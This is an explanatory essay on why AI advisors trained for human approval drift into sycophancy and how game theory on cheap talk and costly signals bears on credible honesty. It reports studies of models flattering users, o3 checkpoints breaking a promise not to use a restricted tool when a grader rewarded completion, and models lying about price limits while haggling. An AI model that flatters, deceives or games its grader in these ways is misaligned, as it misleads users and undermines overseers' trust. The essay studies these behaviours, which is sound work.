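# How an AI advisor trained for approval could credibly signal its honesty

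## Why honest advice is hard to recognise when the advisor is rewarded for approval

Many people now ask AI systems whether a business plan is sound, how to answer an angry relative, or what a blood test means. These systems are large language models, programs that generate text, and their developers train them partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. This training makes the models much more useful, but it can also move their answers away from the models' own assessments and towards what a user already believes or hopes to hear. Researchers call this fault sycophancy.

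Users cannot reliably tell honest praise from sycophancy by reading carefully. A system that assessed a business plan and found it good can give the same reply, word for word, as one that praises every plan. Economists treat this as a problem of credibility between a sender, who knows something and reports on it, and a receiver, who hears the report and has to act. They have studied it among sellers and buyers, job applicants and employers, and workers and bosses. With AI advice, the question is what an honest advisor could do that a flatterer could not easily copy.

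### How approval enters training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust its behaviour, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, graders compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a separate program, the preference model, which scores an answer by estimating how much a grader would like it. The language model then answers new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process favours true answers only to the extent that graders recognise and reward the truth.

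Companies combine several rewards when they train a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The grader can also be another language model that scores answers against a written rubric. An advisor is trained for approval to the extent that its reward depends on how much users or graders like what it writes.

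An advisor can be rewarded for agreeing even when nobody wants flattery. A grader who holds a false belief will mark down an answer that corrects it. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that a grader who lacks the expertise to judge a legal or medical answer goes by its fluency, confidence and length instead. A user who has just shared a plan may enjoy hearing that it is good, and click to approve the answer for that reason.

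### What the evidence shows

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants by asking them to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Their feedback on the same text became more positive when the user added a remark such as "I really like the argument", and more negative when the user said they disliked it. To look for a cause, the paper also analysed which features predicted the preferred answer in 15,000 pairs compared by human graders. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

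"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. That number somewhat overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts and compared it with a correction that gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually won, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

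*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, makes the role of human graders look smaller. It counts agreement as a fault only where the user's claim calls for correction. In the collection of comparisons that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. Two other collections showed gaps of 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. The preference also depended on who was grading. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries leaned slightly against it.

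Training can also reward agreement without human comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, and the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalised answers that challenge them. A small model trained on twenty such rubrics, one at a time, agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, against 36.9% under rubrics for the opposite values. This effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Information supplied after training had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Advisors therefore differ in how readily they agree when they shouldn't,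 and a user has little way to tell from a single conversation how prone their advisor is to doing so.

The best-known failure in a deployed product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The company attributed the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported before launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it, but the trial measured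 the same kind of approval that the update had rewarded too heavily.

Researchers have since measured users' liking for such models more carefully. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models' responses supported the poster in 51% of cases. In experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat, those who got the sycophantic version were more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its integrity 6 to 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest". The models in the study, including GPT-4o,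 are no longer the newest, but the finding about how people react to flattery does not depend on which model produced it.

Newer evidence concerns the grader more than the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task turned out to require. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty.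 For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These were coding tasks and unreleased versions, so the percentages are weak evidence about any advisor on sale. The underlying difficulty still applies to such advisors. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that tries to satisfy the grader and a model that pursues the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

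### The yes-man argument

Economists explained this pattern long before language models existed. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm pays them on subjective evaluations. This can happen even if the supervisor isn't vain. *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the argument in plain words. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and a worker can find a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward the worker only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

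A worker who has no idea what the boss thinks does best under this scheme by reporting honestly, since the best guess at the truth is also the best guess at the boss's view. The trouble starts when the worker gets a hint. Suppose the worker's research points to 100, the worker knows that the boss's figure is 80, and the boss's estimate has four times the error variance of the worker's. Weighing the two figures by their reliability, the best estimate of the truth is

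(4 × 100 + 1 × 80) / 5 = 96.

The report that earns the most is 80. The boss hears 80, takes it for independent confirmation, and has learned nothing.

An AI advisor is in the same position as Prendergast's worker whenever the person rating its answer can't check it and has revealed an opinion. A user does this by writing "I really like this argument" before asking for comments. Prendergast also found that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay entirely to keep its workers honest, even though they will then put in less effort. Developers face a similar trade-off. Ignoring thumbs-down clicks would remove the flattery, but it would also lose useful information, because those clicks usually mean that something went wrong.

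The argument is weaker when advice can later be checked against results. A developer can check whether code runs or a forecast comes true, and reward that result instead of the grader's impression. Kazeev and Phan propose judging advice on a business plan by whether the business proves viable. They also warn that a system rewarded purely for outcomes might learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by overstating someone's chances so that they keep trying.

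### Who the sender is, and what honesty means

"The advisor" can refer to the model that writes the answer or to the company that trains and sells it. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the developer, the AI system, the user and the outside evaluator, and notes that nobody can hold an AI system to account for a lie in the way that an employer or a court can hold an employee. A model has no savings or job to lose, but it can receive less reward during training, which shapes its later behaviour. The company has money, customers and legal liability, so a penalty that would not affect the model can matter a great deal to the company.

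The company may not know how honest its model is, though. In textbook models of signalling, senders usually know their own character and have only to prove it. OpenAI did not know how sycophantic its April 2025 update was before launching it. A company can therefore sincerely promise that its model is honest and be wrong.

Honesty also differs from being right. Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it believes what it says, and truthful if what it says is true. An honest advisor can misjudge a plan, and a flatterer who praises every plan will be right about the good ones. Evans and colleagues also see a loophole in rewarding honesty alone, because a system rewarded for saying something false can pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. An advisor trained for approval might in this way come to sincerely overrate its users' plans.

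An advisor can also be dishonest without saying anything false. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) repeats an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. Mary replies that he has been ill for a fortnight, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. An advisor does the same thing when it lists a plan's real strengths and leaves out the flaw that will make it fail. For a user with a plan to assess, an advisor is honest if its overall verdict matches what it believes, whether or not the verdict is correct.

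### The problem in numbers

The remaining terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. The sender has a type, a hidden trait such as honesty, which the receiver tries to infer. Messages are cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending them, they bind nobody and they cannot be verified. A costly signal is an act that reveals type because the dishonest type loses more by it than the honest type does. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing about type from it. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different messages, so the receiver can tell them apart.

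Take a user whose plan has an even chance of being good. Of the advisors that might be answering, 60% are honest and judge a plan correctly nine times in ten. The other 40% are pleasers, which praise every plan. In 100 such consultations the expected results are these:

| Advisor and plan | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advisor, good plan | 27 | 3 |
| Honest advisor, bad plan | 3 | 27 |
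| Pleaser, good plan | 20 | 0 |
| Pleaser, bad plan | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 30 |

Bayes' rule gives the user's belief after hearing the verdict: take the cases that fit both the hypothesis and the message, and divide by all the cases that fit the message. After praise,

P(good | praise) = (27 + 20) / 70 ≈ 0.67

P(honest | praise) = (27 + 3) / 70 ≈ 0.43.

If the user knew the advisor was honest, praise would mean the plan was 90% likely to be good. Because the advisor might be a pleaser, praise means the plan is only 67% likely to be good. A user who would go ahead only at 75% should therefore ignore praise, including accurate praise from an honest advisor. Criticism is much more informative. Only honest advisors criticise, so criticism shows that the advisor is honest and that the plan is 90% likely to be bad. This holds only as long as pleasers never criticise, and a pleaser that gained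 from being believed would have a reason to start.

By this arithmetic, praise should lower a user's trust in the advisor from 60% to 43%. The participants studied by Cheng and colleagues instead trusted the flattering model more. Unlike the user in the example, they did not know the proportions of honest advisors and pleasers. Still, the result suggests that real users will not discount praise unprompted, and that a sign of honesty has to work on people who are not looking for one.

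Suppose now that the user asks the advisor outright, and it answers "I am honest". An honest advisor will say this. A pleaser will say it too, because it is what the user wants to hear. The probability of the sentence is 1 for both types, so

P(honest | "I am honest") = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6.

The user's estimate of the advisor's honesty is back where it started. A longer or more moving declaration doesn't change that estimate if advisors that only want to please can produce one as readily, and language models are very good at producing text. Cheap talk can convey information when the interests of sender and receiver overlap enough, but a bare claim to honesty does not, because every type of advisor has reason to make it.

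### What a layperson can go on

People faced this difficulty with human experts first. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice cannot judge the matter itself. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- whether other experts agree with one side or the other
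- what people qualified to assess expertise think of them, including their formal credentials
- signs of interests or biases that bear on the question
- their past track records.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that novices are unlikely to do well by judging the dispute themselves, but doubts that judging the experts with such a list will reliably lead to a better-justified opinion either. Some of the evidence on the list is also harder to use with an AI advisor. The user already knows the advisor has a bias, because it was trained for approval, and good arguments are a weaker guide when an advisor trained to please can write fluent ones for any plan. Goldman was also asking mainly which expert knows more, whereas an AI advisor may know that a plan is bad and still endorse it.

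Each kind of evidence can still help if pleasers find it hard to produce. Suppose every honest advisor supplies some sign of honesty, and a fraction *q* of pleasers manage to supply it as well. A user who sees the sign should then believe that the advisor is honest with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*q*).

If all pleasers copy the sign, *q* is 1 and the answer is 60%, the same as for the bare claim to honesty. If half of them copy it, the answer rises to 75%, and if one in ten does, to about 94%. How many will copy it depends on what a pleaser, or the company behind it, would lose by doing so.

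## What words alone can convey

An advisor's verdict on a user's plan can be informative, even though it is as easy to give and as hard to check as a bare claim to honesty, which conveys nothing. How informative it is depends on how closely the advisor's goals match the user's. An advisor trained for approval partly shares the user's goals, because graders reward truth as well as agreement.

### When the advisor's aims are close to the user's

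Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what cheap talk can achieve when the sender and the receiver want slightly different things. In a simple version of their model, the quality of a plan is a number *ω* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The advisor sees *ω* and sends the user a message. The user then chooses an action *a*, such as the share of their savings to put into the plan. The user wants *a* to equal *ω* and loses (*a* − *ω*)². The advisor wants *a* to equal *ω* + *b* and loses (*a* − *ω* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*, the advisor's bias.

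Suppose the advisor's bias *b* is 0.12 and the user believes any number the advisor states. An advisor that sees a quality of 0.50 will report 0.62, because the user will then choose exactly what the advisor wants. A user who knows about the bias will subtract 0.12. The advisor then does best to report 0.74, and the user has to subtract more. Whatever correction the user applies, exact reporting breaks down.

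Vague reporting can survive. The advisor divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval the quality falls in, and the user responds with the midpoint of that interval, which is the best guess. This arrangement is stable if an advisor whose plan lies exactly on a boundary has no preference between the two intervals that meet there. Call three neighbouring boundaries *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂. Naming the lower interval leads the user to choose (*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2, and naming the upper one leads to (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2. The advisor at *t*₁ would like the user to choose *t*₁ + *b*, so it is indifferent when that number lies halfway between the two actions:

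*t*₁ + *b* = (*t*₀ + 2*t*₁ + *t*₂) / 4.

Rearranging gives

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* intervals fit only if

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

With *b* = 0.12, the left-hand side is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so at most two intervals fit. The lower one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one has length 0.74. The advisor can call a plan "weak" if its quality is below 0.26 and "promising" if it is above, and the user will choose 0.13 or 0.63, respectively. If the quality is exactly 0.26, the advisor would like the user to choose 0.38, halfway between those two choices, so it has no reason to misreport the plan's quality.

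The same calculation for other biases gives the results below. The last column compares the user's average squared error with what it would be without advice.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Where they meet | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 42% |
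| 0.25 or more | 1 | – | 100% |

A small bias does little harm, but a bias of 0.25 or more makes the advisor's words useless. The intervals are widest at the top. With a bias of 0.12, "promising" covers almost three quarters of all plans, while "weak" picks out the worst quarter. Praise is vaguer than criticism for much the same reason as in the example with the pleasers. The advisor is under suspicion only when it gives a verdict it would have liked to give anyway.

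The user in this model knows the bias exactly and draws the right conclusion from each message, so nobody is fooled. The bias does harm by reducing how much information the messages convey, which hurts the advisor too. At *b* = 0.12, the advisor's average loss is about 0.050, compared with 0.014 if it could report the exact quality and be believed. It would prefer to commit in advance to exact reporting, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

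The table shows the best case, but any smaller number of intervals is also stable, including one. With a single interval, the user ignores the advisor, and the advisor has no reason to write anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the advisor learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

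### When only approval counts

Unlike a pleaser, the advisor in that model still cares about the truth, since it wants a good plan to get more of the user's money than a bad one. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) studied senders who care only about what the receiver does, such as salespeople on commission or politicians who want votes. Such a sender picks whichever message gets the response it likes best, regardless of the facts. It will therefore use more than one message only if it likes the responses to them equally.

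A user with one plan might go ahead only if at least 75% confident that it is good. If praise would persuade the user, an advisor that wanted the user to go ahead would praise the plan whether or not it was good. A user who was certain that the advisor was of this kind would learn nothing from the praise, would still think the plan 50% likely to be good, and so would not go ahead. In the running example, praise is informative only because 60% of advisors are honest.

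A sender with more than one thing to recommend can do better. Lipnowski and Ravid give the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, with each equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure it is good, and will otherwise keep the status quo. The think tank gets 0 from the status quo, 1 from the first reform and 2 from the second, regardless of which is good. It can't credibly report which reform is good, because a lawmaker who believed it would pass whichever reform it named, and it would always name the second.

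The think tank can be partly believed if it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good, and also one time in three when the first is good. A recommendation of the second reform then makes it

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 75%

likely to be good. The lawmaker is now exactly undecided, and passes it half the time. That gives the think tank an average of 1, the same as it gets from recommending the first reform, which the lawmaker always believes and passes. Since both messages pay the same, the think tank has no reason to depart from the rule. Lipnowski and Ravid's general finding is that such a sender becomes credible by making its favourite message less informative, until that message no longer pays better than the others.

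For a pleaser, the equivalent condition is that criticism must earn as much approval as praise. Suppose users rewarded the two equally, and pleasers responded by criticising half of all plans at random. Out of 100 consultations, 50 would then end in praise and 50 in criticism. Each verdict would be right 74% of the time, up from 67% for praise and down from 90% for criticism. After either verdict, the user would still put the chance that the advisor is honest at 60%.

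The theory also suggests which questions to ask such an advisor. A broker who earns a fee on every trade wants the client to trade but doesn't care whether the client buys or sells. In Lipnowski and Ravid's version, the broker can credibly report only whether the client should hold more or less than a certain amount. A seller with several products who wants only to make a sale can credibly name the best one. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) had already shown that an expert whose bias is obvious can still give credible information by making comparisons. A user with three drafts might therefore learn more by asking which is best than by asking whether one of them is good, provided the user hasn't revealed a favourite. Once the advisor knows the favourite, naming it earns more approval than naming another draft, so the answer is no more informative than praise.

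I would not lean on this too heavily, because the result is fragile.

 

*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that none of the informative equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's setting survives if the receiver is even slightly unsure what the sender wants. The paper itself shows that with two possible states of the world, and a sender who cares slightly about which one is true, some equilibria break down, but the sender can still get the best payoff that cheap talk allows. Users of an AI system are usually more than slightly unsure what its training rewarded.

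### Whether knowing about the bias protects the user

If chatbots flatter by a fairly steady amount, experienced users might learn to subtract it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts this idea into a small model with two users who have different prior beliefs about the best choice. The AI shifts its own estimate towards the choice each user leans towards. Each user subtracts the shift they expect, then averages the result with their prior belief.

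Suppose two people ask how much of $100 to invest in a fund. One is inclined to invest $80 and the other $40, and the AI's own estimate is $60. It flatters each by $10, so it recommends $70 to the first and $50 to the second. Both know about the flattery, correct for it and arrive at $60. If they give this figure and their own view equal weight, they invest $70 and $50, and the gap between them shrinks from $40 to $20. If the AI flatters by $20 while the users still correct for only $10, they end up at $75 and $45. In general,

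change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − initial gap],

where *w* is the weight each user gives to the corrected advice. Flattery of the expected size has no effect on the gap. Unexpected flattery keeps people further apart, but it drives them further apart than they started only if the excess is more than half the initial gap.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the user can subtract the AI's slant because the AI's payoff is assumed to depend on its message, however the user reacts. The AI gains by agreeing with the user and loses by departing from its own estimate, so its slant stays the same when the user starts to discount what it says. The advisor in Crawford and Sobel's model cares about what the user does, so it responds to discounting by exaggerating more. Conlon and Schwardmann's assumption may fairly describe a model whose training is over. It is less safe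 for a model that developers keep retraining on the reactions of users who have learned to discount praise.

Uncertainty about the slant also has a price. The weight *w* is

*w* = *U* / (*U* + *E* + *S*),

where *U* is the variance of the user's prior belief, *E* the variance of the AI's error and *S* the variance of its slant. If *U* and *E* are both 1 and the user knows the slant exactly, *w* is one half. If *S* is 2, *w* falls to one quarter. An honest advisor that users cannot tell from a flatterer has less influence than it deserves, even with users who correct perfectly on average.

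Conlon and Schwardmann then ran an experiment with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decision tasks, which included dividing money between savings and a fund, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks, first stating which way they were leaning and then deciding either alone or after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations it was also told to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

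Even without that instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings, which was about 1.03 standard deviations among those who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who answered a survey, 82% predicted that the gap would widen. The more flattering version, in which 77% of considerations were supportive, left the gap roughly as wide as it was without AI.

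The experiment shows that slanted advice can still be useful, but it is weaker evidence that users correct for the slant. Under the model's formula, people who expect no flattery will also converge if the flattery is small compared with their initial disagreement. The best evidence that users correct for the slant is that people who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, while the rest converged by only 0.10. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and they also found the conversations more useful.

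Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the flattering one. The two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues had some people discuss one of their own quarrels, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity.

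Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by simulation. Their simulated user starts out giving two competing claims, such as that a vaccine is safe or that it is dangerous, a 50% chance each. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot passes on one of them at random. A sycophantic one passes on whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, and invents it if necessary. The user then updates by Bayes' rule. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

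A user who took every reply for impartial almost never became certain of something false with an impartial chatbot, but did so half the time with one that was always sycophantic. False certainty became much rarer when the user knew exactly how the chatbot worked, except for how often it was sycophantic, which the user had to infer from the conversation. It was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that, the flattery was so obvious that users stopped listening.

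Even a chatbot that stated only true facts, but chose the ones that suited the user, raised the rate of false certainty among informed users once 20% of its replies were sycophantic. It misled these users more often than the chatbot that invented evidence, probably because selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence.

An informed user who starts at 50% and updates correctly can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they considered possible at the start. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small, but add that a small rate matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real users are also worse at updating than the simulated ones. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but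 went on believing it.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann measure the average effect on many people, while Chandra and colleagues count the rare conversations that go badly wrong. Chandra and colleagues' informed users also behave sensibly on average, moving towards the truth when the chatbot is mostly impartial and staying near 50% when it isn't.

The remaining difference comes from how flattery enters the message. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the message is always the AI's real estimate plus a shift, so a user who knows the size of the shift can recover the estimate. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a sycophantic reply replaces the evidence that an impartial one would have given, so the user can't recover that evidence and can only guess whether a given reply was genuine. The user's opinion also shapes the next reply, so an early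 run of misleading evidence can reinforce itself for 100 rounds. Conlon and Schwardmann's model has a single message, and the conversations in their experiment ran to about nine messages. Their setting seems closer to a quick question about a plan than to weeks of discussing it with the same chatbot, which looks more like the simulation.

### What happens when the advisor discloses its bias

An obvious remedy is to have the advisor disclose the bias, as doctors and financial advisors often must. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can backfire. People discounted a biased advisor's advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict of interest, and advisors exaggerated more after disclosing it. Some advisors felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. They also had a strategic reason to do so, because they expected clients to discount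 their advice. The same escalation rules out exact reporting in Crawford and Sobel's model, but real clients don't discount enough to offset the exaggeration.

Later work has qualified the result but not overturned it. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both of the advisors' motives experimentally and again found that disclosure could hurt the people it was meant to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisors advise clients on the value of jars of coins in a market where reputation mattered. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

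Other laboratory studies have found that feedback, sanctions or social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to real advice. In their view, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. An AI system's sycophancy is rarely that clear. A user who reads that "this assistant may tend to agree with you" can't tell how much to discount its advice, and an honest assistant could carry the same notice as a sycophantic one.

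Showing a warning presumably doesn't make a language model feel entitled to exaggerate, but training could still teach it to exaggerate strategically. If warned users discount mild praise, it will take stronger praise to earn their approval, and a model rewarded for approval will learn to give it. None of these disclosure experiments tested this with AI advisors.

### How language models behave as senders

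*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) used Crawford and Sobel's game to test eight language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw the value of *ω*, its own bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message. The researchers collected nearly 40,000 messages.

The models' messages were more informative than theory predicts. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully revealing), they averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the bias, while the most informative equilibrium would have scored between 0.18 and 0.53. In most cases a model stated the true value plus its bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. People also reveal more than predicted in laboratory versions of the game, though they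 reveal less as interests diverge.

Some of the models could play the equilibrium when the researchers supplied the number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, while older models without step-by-step reasoning never did. The models had no incentive to play it unprompted, because the receiver was a statistical program that didn't respond strategically. It was fitted to each model's own messages, so it learned the constant offset and removed it. Against that receiver, with a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss was 0.014 with exact reporting and would have been 0.050 with the vague equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

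In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled over groceries as buyer and seller. In some rounds, one side knew both parties' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another language model then rated how honest the better-informed side was about its own limit, on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information and 4 meant full candour. All five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3. In one exchange, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice offered it at $1.95 as a "fair price". A second judge ranked the models similarly but counted more outright lies.

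The deception did not lead to better deals. The side with less information did better, mainly because it opened with bolder offers. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit got it better prices but made it less honest, even though deception was not part of the reward. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. This was one small model, but the result is a warning about any advisor whose reward depends on the other party's response.

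Earlier models lied more when lying was useful. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested eight models, each of which chose a move in a simple game and then described it to an opponent. When the opponent had yet to move, Llama 3 70B misreported its move in 71 of 144 competitive games and Claude Opus in 32. When the opponent had already moved, so a lie could achieve nothing, Llama misreported in only 25 and Claude Opus in 5. A reminder that lying is wrong cut the number from 32 to 13 for Claude Opus, but only from 71 to 58 for Llama.

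GPT-5.5 took part in both of the 2026 studies. It revealed nearly everything in the number game but misled its opponents when haggling over the price of rice. A user who had seen only the number game would have wrongly expected it to haggle honestly.

Even without the bargaining results, candour in the number game would be poor evidence of honesty, because a selfish advisor had reason to behave the same way. Exact reporting was its best strategy against a receiver that corrected for the bias. Against a user who takes the number literally, its best strategy is also to state the true value plus the bias. An advisor that sees a plan of quality 0.50 reports 0.62, and the user believes it and takes the action the advisor wanted. If every pleaser would reveal as much as an honest advisor in this game, candour leaves the user's belief that the advisor is honest unchanged at 60%.

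## Unwelcome advice and guarantees as costly signals

A costly signal is one that a pleaser would lose more by sending than an honest advisor would. An honest advisor could try to send one by giving users advice they don't want to hear, which loses approval, or by promising to pay if its advice proves wrong, which puts money at risk.

### When a cost separates the honest from the dishonest

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how workers can use education to show that they are able, even if it teaches them nothing useful. Suppose able workers produce 2, other workers produce 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs an able worker *y*/2 and a less able one *y*. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level *s*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises a worker's pay by 1. If *s* is between 1 and 2, this raise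 exceeds the cost of the education for able workers but not for the others, so only able workers reach the required level.

If education were an equal burden for more and less able workers, either both groups would get it or neither would, so it wouldn't help employers tell them apart. Similarly, a burdensome act is evidence of an advisor's honesty only if a dishonest advisor would find it more burdensome or gain less from it.

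A signal can separate types and still leave those who send it worse off than if nobody could signal. If 60% of workers are able and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average product of 1.6. Able workers who have to study end up with at most 1.5 after subtracting the cost of studying. An honest advisor might likewise lose more by signaling than it gains. But its signal also helps the user make a better decision, a benefit missing from Spence's example.

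Generative AI has already weakened one signal of this kind. Bauer (2026) points out in *Three Ceilings* that a rigorous legal memorandum used to be expensive to produce, especially for an incompetent provider. Once any provider can generate a persuasive document for almost nothing, the document no longer shows that its provider is competent.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a direct cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's game. The cost might come from random audits with penalties, the work of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying, and it rises more steeply the further a claim is from the truth. Suppose the advisor from the previous section, with a bias *b* of 0.12, loses *k*(*m* − *ω*)² by claiming a quality of *m* for a plan of quality *ω*. Exaggerating slightly more moves the user's action towards the one the advisor wants, which is worth an amount proportional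 to *b*, but it also increases the loss by an amount proportional to *k* times the exaggeration so far. For all but the weakest plans, these effects balance when the exaggeration is about *b*/*k*.

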